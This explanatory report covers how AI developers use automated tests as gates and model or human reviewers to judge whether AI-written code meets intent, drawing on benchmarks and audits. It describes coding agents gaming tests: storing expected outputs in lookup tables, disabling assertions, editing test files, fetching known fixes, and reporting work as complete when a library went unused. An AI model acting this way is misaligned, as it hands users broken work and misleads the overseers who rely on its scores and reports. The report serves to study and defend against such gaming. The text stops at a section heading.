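# Automated Checks as Gates and Separate Reviewers of Intent in AI Development

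## What the arrangement is and the terms it uses

AI developers use other programs to check much of what their systems produce. A test suite runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected output; a grading script compares a model's final answer with a stored one. These checks take few resources to run, but an AI system that aims to pass them can often do so without doing what anybody wanted. One response is to let automated checks reject work but never approve it. A separate reviewer, either a person or another model, then judges whether the remaining work does its job. The system that did the work has no way to optimize against this reviewer's verdict.

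### One task, three programs

Suppose a company wants a small database program that takes queries in SQL, the standard language for querying tables, and returns the right rows. The company gives the job to a coding agent, a language model that runs commands, edits files and reads the results in a loop. The agent gets a written specification, a set of tests, and an instruction to make the tests pass. Each test covers one feature of SQL: SELECT picks columns, JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY puts rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition.

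*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents this task and 29 others. The agents see the single-feature tests (the visible tests) but not a second suite (the held-out tests) that combines the same features in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so the held-out tests add no requirements.

An honest program works out which tables and columns a query involves and stores that information in one place, where every feature can use it. Given a query for the departments whose average salary exceeds some figure, the program joins employees to departments, groups the result and filters the groups, even though no visible test combines all three steps.

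Another program might contain no database and just look up each test query in a stored list of expected answers. Zhao and colleagues caught an agent doing this on a different task, writing a C compiler. The agent ran the public test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up its answers in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

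In the most common failure, which is less blatant, the program has real code for every feature and each piece works by itself, but the pieces share no record of what the others have done. For example, when a query groups rows by a column that came from a join, the grouping code cannot find the column. One such database program passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

| Program | Visible tests | New data, one feature at a time | Features combined |
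|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | pass | pass | pass |
| Memorizes the tests | pass | fail | fail |
| Features work only singly | pass | pass | mostly fail |

The visible tests therefore give the same result for all three programs. Changing the test data would expose the lookup table but not the program with isolated features. To expose both, somebody has to think of testing several features at once. A competent engineer reading the code would probably spot the lookup table in a minute. The missing shared record is harder to see, particularly in a program of many thousands of lines.

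### The vocabulary

The *author* is the system or person that produces the work, which in this story is the agent. The *intent* is what the company wanted, including anything the specification leaves out. Nobody can measure intent directly. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that people often cannot state their full intent until a counterexample shows them what they forgot. Developers therefore measure a *proxy*, a stand-in such as the share of tests passed.

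A *gate* is an automated check that work must pass before it goes any further, but nobody treats passing it as proof of quality. If a sound test fails, the program has an error somewhere, but passing every test shows only that the program is right on the tested inputs, which is also true of a lookup table that stores the expected answers.

A *reviewer*, or judge, is a person or model other than the author that decides whether the work meets the intent. Reviewers and gates can both make a *false accept*, which lets bad work through, or a *false alarm*, which flags good work. For example, the Qwen Team found tests with a typo in the expected output, so a correct program would fail. The usual term, "false positive", is ambiguous because people who write about tests and people who write about monitoring use it in opposite senses. The Qwen Team uses it to mean an incorrect solution that passes.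 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which searched its own evaluation records for cheating in 2025, uses it to mean an innocent solution that a reviewer flagged.

*Gaming*, or reward hacking, is scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats the intent behind it. Sources differ on whether it requires a motive. *The Verification Horizon* reserves the term for an agent that actively exploits a leak, such as by fetching the real fix from the internet, and treats a pass that comes from thin tests as an ordinary error. Zhao and colleagues count both as gaming. They measure it as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, which gives the program with isolated features a gap of 65 points, though they grant that the agent did nothing deliberate. Plain inability can also produce such a gap, since combining features is harder than building them one by one. CAISI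 considers only whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. That seems the better choice for anyone deciding whether to ship the database, since it will break on the same queries whether or not the agent had a motive.

### How a score turns into pressure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains this in terms of optimization, which amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

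Earlier in the C compiler run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent favoured whichever candidate scored best on the visible tests, so it selected the lookup table over the real compiler.

No model's weights changed in that run. Training adds a different kind of pressure because it does change the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Any score developers use this way is a *training signal*. If the reward for the database task is 1 when all the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, all three programs get a reward of 1, and training reinforces whatever habits produced them.

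*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses *r\** for the developers' actual objective and *r̃* for the reward used in training. It calls the reward misspecified whenever *r̃* does not rank outputs in the same order as *r\**. In the database example, *r\** ranks the honest program first, while *r̃* gives all three programs the same score. The tie is enough to do damage because the lookup table takes so much less work.

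Replacing the tests with a better scorer does not solve the problem. Developers also train on scores from a model that predicts human ratings, or from an AI judge, and Wang and colleagues argue that each of these reduces a rich objective to a cruder signal that a model can learn to exploit. A reviewer's verdicts also become a proxy for the objective if they are used in training.

### Where developers use it

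The arrangement appears in four places in AI development, one of which is the reward. The Qwen Team trains coding agents on test results, which show whether a patch works but not how the agent arrived at it. The team therefore added a monitor that examines the *trajectory*, the full record of an agent's commands, file views, edits and outputs.

Training data is filtered earlier in the process. The Qwen Team builds its training tasks from past fixes in public code repositories, and each task's test script has to fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. This check is a gate in the strict sense, but a script can pass it and still test something that the written instruction never mentions. So a model judge explores the repository and decides whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. Some instructions depended on private Slack discussions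 that no agent could read.

The most familiar example of this arrangement is merging code. When someone proposes a change to a shared codebase, the project's automated tests typically run first, and then a colleague reads the change and approves it. Zhao and colleagues argue that agents now produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the only oversight.

The fourth place is the scoring of evaluations, where the work under review is a model's attempt at a benchmark task. CAISI distinguishes what an evaluator intends, such as having the agent fix a specified issue, from what the grading function actually measures, which is whether the code passes the unit tests. In one of its runs, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that triggered an assertion, a line of code that halts a program when something is wrong. The model disabled the assertion and passed. CAISI had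 too many transcripts for people to read, so it used models to flag suspicious ones, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported. For benchmarks where rule-breaking is common, it suggests adding a model judge that fails any attempt that breaks the rules, even if the code passes the tests.

### The older practice

Organizations worked this way long before coding agents existed. Accountants call it separation of duties. The clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it, so fraud takes two people, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

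Software engineering has a more demanding version of this arrangement, called independent verification and validation. Verification checks whether a product conforms to its requirements. Validation, an older term for the review of intent, checks whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. NASA's software engineering handbook requires the practice, under *SWE-141*, for the agency's most critical projects, including human spaceflight. The handbook's reason is that developers may have conflicts of interest or unconscious biases when they assess their own work.

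The standard on the subject is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE (2025) publishes the current edition, which covers systems and hardware as well as software. An annex to the older edition from IEEE (2005) defines independence by three parameters:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools, or check any shared ones, in case a common tool masks an error.
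- Managerial independence means that the reviewers answer to a separate organization. They choose what to examine and how, and they report their findings without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the reviewers' budget and so cannot starve the review when a deadline slips.

Where a software failure could cost lives, regulations and standards generally require all three. A company that reviews its software with its own staff compromises all three. One reason IEEE gives is that reviewers who share the developers' assumptions can overlook errors the developers missed because of those same assumptions, and this applies directly to AI.

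### Context, model and training signal

Independence is harder to define when the reviewer is a model, because the same weights can be used to write the work in one session and review it in another. It helps to ask separately what the reviewer has read, which model it is, and where its verdict goes.

Separation of context is about what the reviewer has read. A reviewer with a *fresh context* works in a new session. That session might include the specification and the finished database program, but not the conversation in which the author chose the program's design and justified its shortcuts.

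Separation of model means that the reviewer has different weights from the author, and preferably a different training history, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. In an August 2026 essay on reward hacking, the machine learning blogger Beren says that an agent's appeal against a verifier's ruling should go to a separately trained verifier, since the original one would most likely repeat its mistake.

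Separation of training signal concerns how developers use the verdict. A *held-out judge* is one whose verdicts developers use to measure or select work or models, but never to update weights. Selection also puts pressure on a judge, though of a different kind than training does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments because a high score from the reward model that guided the training is not enough.

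Beren describes a scheme in which the model gets a chance after each task to confess any cheating and earns a reward for an honest confession. If that reward also reinforced the model's actions during the task, the model would learn to cheat in ways that are easy to confess, in order to earn the reward. Beren would keep the confession reward separate from the task reward, but acknowledges that the separation may be imperfect. If the same model also learns to predict what the verifier will miss, that training changes the weights it uses for the task.

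Any of these separations can hold without the others. If the database agent's model reviews its own program in a new session, the context is separate but the model is the same. If another company's model reads the author's entire conversation before judging, the reviewer is a different model but shares the author's context. Even when a different model reviews the program in a fresh session, using its verdict as the reward in the next training run teaches the author what the reviewer will accept.

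IEEE's technical independence roughly covers context and model, but nothing in the annex corresponds to the training signal. Its managerial and financial rules stop developers from pressuring reviewers, whereas in training the reviewer's verdicts influence the author. The annex even encourages influence in that direction by recommending a close working relationship so that findings get back into development quickly. Human developers also learn from such findings, but they don't go through thousands of graded attempts to satisfy the same reviewer.

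## What automated checks catch and how they are gamed

A gate checks part of the work and returns a pass or a fail. How useful the result is depends on which part the gate checks and how much the author knows about the check. Developers use five main kinds of gate on AI-written code.

| Gate | What goes in | What it can decide | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | The program, run on inputs the author has seen | Whether those inputs give the expected outputs | How the program handles any other input |
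| Held-out tests | The finished program, run on inputs the author has not seen | Whether the program works beyond the cases the author worked on | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
| Detection of test edits | The list of changed files | Whether the author touched the tests | Whether the change was legitimate |
| Static analysis | The source code, without running it | Whether the code contains a given pattern, type error or forbidden call | Whether the program does its job |
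| Isolated grader | A copy of the work, in a place the author cannot write to | Whether the score comes from the original tests | Whether those tests are any good |

An isolated grader mostly protects the other gates and checks little by itself.

### Visible and held-out tests

Ordinary tests catch many bugs. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) planted 1,962 small bugs in agent-written code for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark's own tests caught 77% of the bugs, tests that the agents had added caught 68%, and the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%. Planted bugs can fall anywhere in the code, but an agent working towards a set of tests fixes whatever those tests catch, so the mistakes left in its program are mostly the ones they miss.

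*SpecBench*, the source of the database example, measures how far visible tests overstate a program's quality under that kind of pressure. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. For each task, Zhao and colleagues also wrote a reference program that passes both sets, so they know a program can do so without gaming the tests. They score each program by its gap, the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

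The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Each ran inside a search procedure that repeatedly gave it an earlier draft to improve. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, so the visible score was useless for telling good programs from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely.

Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task.

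Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which multiply much faster than single-feature tests do. Some of the trend may also come from lower test coverage rather than program length itself. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the programs are about nine times as long.

Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had larger gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap. Longer search did not reliably help, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse. Claude Code's gap stayed between 43 and 48 points under all three search procedures.

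An earlier study by the same group found a similar pattern in GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran by itself, but the hidden score was how fast a whole model trained when using it. The difference between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26 points after 10 steps of search to 58 points after 100.

### How much of the gap is gaming

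Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, although inability can also produce one. One of their experiments helps distinguish the two. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. If the agents had neglected combinations only because no test rewarded them, the gap should have closed. On the database task it fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The agents probably lacked the ability to complete those tasks.

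SpecBench's gap shrinks as models get stronger, which also suggests that the gap is largely about ability. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI audit describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to see how often they would cheat. More capable models generally cheated more, so it would be odd for the gap to shrink if it mainly measured willingness to cheat. Zhao and colleagues also found that deliberate exploits were rare when they inspected programs by hand.

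A gap between visible and held-out test results can appear even when a compiler handles combinations of features well. Zhao and colleagues ran their compiler tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, using a different public test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It did very well on valid programs that combined features. The public suite checked only that valid programs run correctly, and nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, which the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error.

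A gap of zero doesn't show that a program works either, since some of the agents' compilers did not work at all and so failed both sets equally. The held-out pass rate is a better guide to whether to use a program, and the gap is mainly useful for correcting visible scores. Visible scores seem to need the same correction outside SpecBench. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents given a handful of example cases built other agents, and none came close to meeting the full requirement on held-out cases.

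### When the tests replace the job

SpecBench's agents always have some visible tests, so the benchmark cannot show how those tests affect the work. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compares the same task with and without visible tests. It used GitHub's Copilot coding agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each version of the agent had to take an interactive data table built in the web framework React and rebuild it in Angular, another framework. The instructions asked for a reusable library that other developers could add to their own applications.

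Ma and colleagues scored the results with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A browser cannot display a library by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application, which was supposed to use the library for its table.

In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests at any time and see the names of failed tests, but not the test code. One of these agents ignored the tests, and its library passed 161. The libraries from the remaining eleven runs passed 221 or 222.

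In seven of those eleven, part or all of the library was unused or missing. The agent had written the behaviour directly into the demo, so the table worked only there. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but its final message listed the library's components as done.

To confirm the diagnosis, Ma and colleagues emptied the library's functions and reran the tests. All 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one run whose demo didn't use the library, while 12 of the 29 failed in a run whose demo did.

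Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because a correct library passes all 222 tests and the agents could not read the test code. It clearly counts as gaming under the broader definition, which requires only that a high score defeats the intent. Telling the agents not to do it had mixed results. In half of the runs with tests, the instructions described the tests as an aid and not the goal. Under that wording, the Claude version kept its library intact in all three of its runs, while the GPT version bypassed most of its library in both of the runs where it used the tests.

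The study used one task, two agents and three repeats of each condition, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The tests also helped, since the agents that used them got dozens of behaviours right that the others missed. But more tests of the same sort would not have exposed the dead libraries, because they would all have gone through the demo. Ma and colleagues found the dead libraries by checking in the source code whether the demo ever called the library.

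### Checks on the code and on the test files

Static analysis works well for narrow questions, such as whether one piece of code calls another. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming projects, uses source checks only for rules that the instructions state, such as which language to use or which old interface to remove.

Static analysis does worse when the pattern it looks for only hints at a fault. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran bug checkers over the code that four agents wrote in 20 small projects. The checkers flagged 31 places, and Dhuri read each one and found that all were false alarms. The projects were only about a hundred lines long, so the false-alarm rate may be quite different in large ones. A warning also can't block code if the code's author can dismiss it. In one of the failed runs that Zeng and colleagues describe,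 the agent's own type checker flagged 11 methods, and the agent decided they were acceptable.

Weakening a test is the crudest way to pass it, but a check that flags every change to a test file would also flag honest agents, which often change test files. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of agents' successful patches on SWE-bench Verified edit a test file, usually to add tests for the fix. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes in public projects, 472 of 1,259 fixes changed test files, and only 3 of those 472 removed tests without adding or modifying any.

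An alarm on every edit would therefore go off mostly for ordinary work. An alarm on deletions would go off less often, but it would miss a changed expected value. Many of the edits in *Merged, Not Measured* regenerate "golden files", which store the output a program should produce. Regenerating one replaces the stored output with whatever the program prints now. This is correct after an intended change, but an author could also do it to hide a bug, and the list of changed files would look the same in both cases.

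Forbidding test edits would also lose useful tests. Tests that agents added or strengthened caught 102 of the planted bugs that SWE-bench Verified's own tests had missed. But these tests cannot replace independent ones, because they repeat the agent's misunderstandings. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written, which violated the standard in its own workspace. The sensible arrangement is to let agents add tests and to grade their work with a separate set that they cannot change.

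### Keeping the author away from the grader

CAISI found GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1 editing test code on SWE-bench Verified, in some cases to change the expected output or skip a failing test. None of the edits CAISI recorded improved a model's score, because the benchmark restores its test files before scoring.

The checks missed other kinds of cheating. CAISI divides them into grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the scoring function without solving the task, and solution contamination, where it finds information about the answer that it would not have in the real setting.

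- On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests, among them the one where it disabled the assertion. In two other cases o3 looked up a later version of the software, which already contained the fix.
- On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and o3 once.
- On CVE-Bench, agents must use a particular software vulnerability to achieve some effect on a server. GPT-4o was meant to send a request that traps the server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader accepted that.

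Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. CAISI's search tool could have missed some cases. Even a perfectly isolated grader would not have stopped o3 from reading the later version of the code, because the submitted code looks like any other correct fix. Catching this requires a monitor that reads the trajectory, like the Qwen Team's.

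A grader that runs code written by an agent needs more protection than restoring the test files. Zeng and colleagues copy the agent's workspace into a separate container and rebuild the program from source. The program runs under an account that can neither write the score nor read the expected outputs. Before computing the score, the grader shuts down any process the agent left running. If the build fails or some tests do not run, the score is zero.

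They arrived at these rules by attacking their own graders. Early versions let submitted code overwrite its score or read the answers. One encryption routine stored its outputs and returned them when inputs repeated. It appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution, so the grader now changes the input on every timed call.

Many benchmarks have weaker protection. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team got near-perfect scores on most of eight agent benchmarks without solving a single task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models, which could not see the graders, to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). Because the models were told to cheat, this figure measures how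 many tasks are exploitable and does not show how often a model would look for an exploit without being asked.

Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs. One model, the hacker, looks for a way to pass without doing the task, and a second model patches the grader to block it. A third, the solver, attempts the task honestly, and the patch stays only if the solver still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker can't find another exploit or the budget runs out.

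To test the result, they had a stronger model try exploits that others had published. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers general command-line work. The difference is probably mainly because all the KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same grader, so one repair protects every task, while much of the test logic in Terminal Bench is specific to each task.

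The loop includes a solver because a patch can also block honest work. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved money by checking patches against one reference solution instead of a solver model. One patch then banned a legitimate way of compiling GPU code, and the loop missed the error because the reference solution did not use that method. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a method that likewise uses successful exploits to guide repairs and then checks that an honest solution can still pass.

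Restrictions on the agent raise the same problem. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the agency runs its coding evaluations fully offline but lets agents in its cybersecurity evaluations install packages and visit approved sites, because real security work requires this access. CAISI also found that one of its rules had been too broad. The rule barred agents from looking up further details of a vulnerability online, but its wording also seemed to prohibit downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do.

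### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 largely to remove unfair tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138.

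OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500, which experts had already screened carefully.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes the tests before they start. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three, so models that fixed only the described bug failed the tests for the other two.

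Flawed tests can also reward a model for remembering a project rather than for programming well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A capable programmer who had never seen the project would probably have failed.

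OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Many tests were too strict, but for 9.4% of the tasks, engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little.

Zeng and colleagues try to avoid both faults by deriving the instructions and the tests from the same published material, such as a language specification. Their tests also work almost entirely from outside the program, through its command line, network protocol or file format, so a correct solution can have any internal structure. This would have prevented the `get_annotation` problem. But Ma and colleagues' tests also worked from outside, and they passed libraries that nothing used. If somebody wants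 the code structured a certain way, the instructions have to specify it and another check has to cover it.

Sometimes instructions conflict. Dhuri gave agents a one-page file of rules. One rule told them to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another told them to do exactly what the task asked, which did not include such keys. Three agents followed the task. Codex added the keys, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, because Dhuri had written the tests on the assumption that agents would follow the task. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that all tests passed but failed more than half of the hidden ones. Its report was true of the tests it had added itself. Whether its programs were wrong depends on what the person who wrote the rules meant, and the hidden tests were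 based on only one interpretation.

### What a pass and a fail justify

Even with a properly isolated grader, how far to trust a pass beyond the tested inputs is partly an empirical question. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) examined 4,487 passing solutions by frontier models on five coding benchmarks. For each solution, one model looked for requirements in the task description that the solution might violate and wrote new tests for them. The benchmark's reference solution had to pass these tests, and a second model discarded any that checked for more than the description required.

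Of the solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one valid new test. Counting those as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one case, an agent had to produce a compressed file smaller than a given baseline. It cut the end off a valid file, and the result was no longer a compressed file, but it passed the official test because that test compared only the lengths. The results depend on models to decide what a task requires, but anyone can rerun the test behind each rejection.

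On benchmarks like these, it is reasonable to expect about one in three passing solutions to violate a requirement. The rate should be higher where the code's author could see the tests and the program is large, and lower where many independent tests cover combinations of features and invalid inputs. Zhao and colleagues note that model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did on the EvilGenie benchmark, so adding held-out tests is not always the best remedy.

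A failed test means that the program's behavior doesn't match what the test requires. Usually the program is at fault, but this becomes less certain as whoever writes the programs improves, because real errors become rarer while the broken tests remain. Suppose a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, failing 100 of the 500 problems. If it passes 31 of the 82 flawed ones, the other 51 make up about half of its failures.

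A failed test is still reason enough to hold work back, since someone can then check whether the test or the work is wrong. It is a weaker reason to discard the work or mark down the model that produced it, particularly when several strong models fail the same test in the same place.

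## How a model reviewer judges whether the intent was met

Yao and colleagues found that about a third of passing solutions break some requirement in the task description. Catching these violations requires comparing each solution with the description, which developers increasingly use a language model to do.

### One review, step by step

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* contains a complete recipe for reviewing pull requests, which programmers use to propose changes to shared code. When someone opens or updates a pull request, a script fetches the code as it would be after the change and starts a new model session that can read the code but not alter it. The prompt contains a list of the changed files and the diff, which shows every added or removed line with five lines of surrounding code.

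OpenAI tells the model that another engineer wrote the change. It asks the model to report problems with correctness, performance, security, maintainability or developer experience, but only those that the change introduced and the author can act on. The model must then decide whether the whole patch is correct.

The answer has a fixed format so that a program can read it. Each finding has a title, an explanation, a file and line range, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence between 0 and 1. The answer also labels the whole patch "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with a reason and a separate confidence figure. A second script posts the findings as comments on the relevant lines.

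Nothing in this recipe stops the merge, but other companies let the reviewer's findings block it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's reviewer, which can approve a change or block it. The reviewer also applies the company's written engineering rules, and it withholds approval when a change breaks a "must" rule that the company has chosen to enforce. Cloudflare counts close to 230,000 rule violations since it introduced the rules in 2026, of which almost 16,000 led the reviewer to withhold approval. At Anthropic, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* (2026), a Japanese news report, every finding blocks the merge until the author fixes it or closes it with a stated reason.

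OpenAI's script gives the model no description of what the change is for. The model can look for bugs, but it has to infer the purpose from the code, so it could easily approve a well-made solution to the wrong problem. Anthropic's reviewer also reads the purpose stated in the pull request and checks whether the change achieves it.

How much a reviewer can find depends heavily on such choices. In the database example, each kind of material would add something different.

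| What the reviewer has | What it could learn about the database program |
|---|---|
| Task text | The specification requires queries that combine features |
| Finished code | The program looks its answers up in a stored list |
| Rest of the repository | Another program relies on the names of the returned columns |
| Trajectory | The agent copied the list from the expected test outputs |
| Running program | A query that joins two tables and groups the result fails |

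The memorizing program is easy to judge. A reviewer with the specification and the code finds a long list of queries paired with results, and no code that could join two tables. The specification requires a program that answers any valid query, so the reviewer's verdict is "incorrect", with a top-priority finding that points to the list. To confirm this, the reviewer can change a value in one of the tables, repeat a listed query, and see that the answer stays the same. The trajectory would show how the list came about, but the reviewer doesn't need it to reject the program.

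The program whose features work only one at a time takes more effort to review. The reviewer has to trace a joined column into the grouping code, or write a query that combines the features and run it, as some judges used in training do when they operate the finished program.

### EvilGenie

In *EvilGenie* (November 2025, revised May 2026), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared a model judge with two automated checks on agents that had the opportunity to cheat. They used 154 problems labeled "hard" from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, an agent got a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script to run them. The agent had ten minutes and could read and edit all four files, so it could copy answers from the test file or rewrite the script.

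The agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gabor and colleagues looked for gaming in three ways:

- They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one.
- They flagged any edit to the test file or the script, and any deletion.
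- They gave a model judge the problem statement and the final solution, without the tests or the trajectory. The judge had to decide whether the solution was gaming, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt, and quote the code that showed it.

A person then examined the flagged submissions and those that GPT-5 had called heuristic but that passed every test, 27 cases in total. Gabor and colleagues counted hard-coded answers and tampering with the tests as gaming. They put heuristics, which follow some real method but don't solve the whole problem, in a separate class of undesirable behaviour.

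Only Gemini CLI touched the test files, and in most of those cases it deleted them after its correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues confirmed 12 cases of gaming among the other two agents' 308 submissions and counted the errors that seven judges made on them. They counted errors separately for nine problems that they call ambiguous because the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

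| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Misses, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On the clear problems, GPT-5 had no known misses and one false alarm, in which it labeled a legitimate solution a heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter.

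### Why held-out tests added little

On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught some gaming that the held-out tests missed, and the tests caught none that GPT-5 missed. Two of Claude Code's three hard-coded solutions stored only a few answers and failed even the visible tests. A rule that flags programs for passing the visible tests and failing the held-out ones would miss both, but a judge reading the code can see the stored answers even if they didn't work.

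The rule also flagged three honest solutions from Codex and Claude Code. Each was too slow or missed an edge case, and each failed just one held-out test.

Claude Code wrote about 30 heuristics on the 145 clear problems. One tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Three of the heuristics passed every test, visible and held-out. Gabor and colleagues blame the poor spread of LiveCodeBench's test cases. The held-out tests were a random sample of the same cases, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones.

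The result is therefore about held-out tests of this kind. SpecBench's combined-feature tests exposed flaws in programs that would have passed a random sample of the visible tests. Contest solutions are also unusually easy for a model to judge because they are short and the problem statement defines the right answer exactly. Gabor and colleagues note that in ImpossibleBench, which uses "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench's large projects than on contest problems.

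### When the task and its tests disagree

One of the ambiguous problems asks for a pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For the input 1, any pair whose second number is 1 meets them, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1). An agent is very unlikely to pass without copying that pair from the test file. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

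GPT-5's two false alarms here came from solutions that calculated the right number but hard-coded how many decimal places to print, because the tests required a different number of places each time. Gabor and colleagues did not count this as gaming, since the program had calculated the number itself. Both of its misses involved a problem with a wrong test case, which expected a 0 where the problem statement allowed only positive integers. The agent had added special code to produce the wrong answer. Without seeing the tests, the judge could easily have taken that code for an honest mistake.

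Showing the judge the tests might have fixed the misses, but it would not have settled what the agent should have done. The problem statement and the tests are both evidence of what the task's author wanted, and here they conflict. Gabor and colleagues concede that nearly all of GPT-5's errors on these problems are defensible, and that an agent that repairs a faulty test so that it accepts every correct answer may be helping its user. Some of these problems may have no right verdict, and if so, no verdict on them can be called an error.

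### How much twelve cases can show

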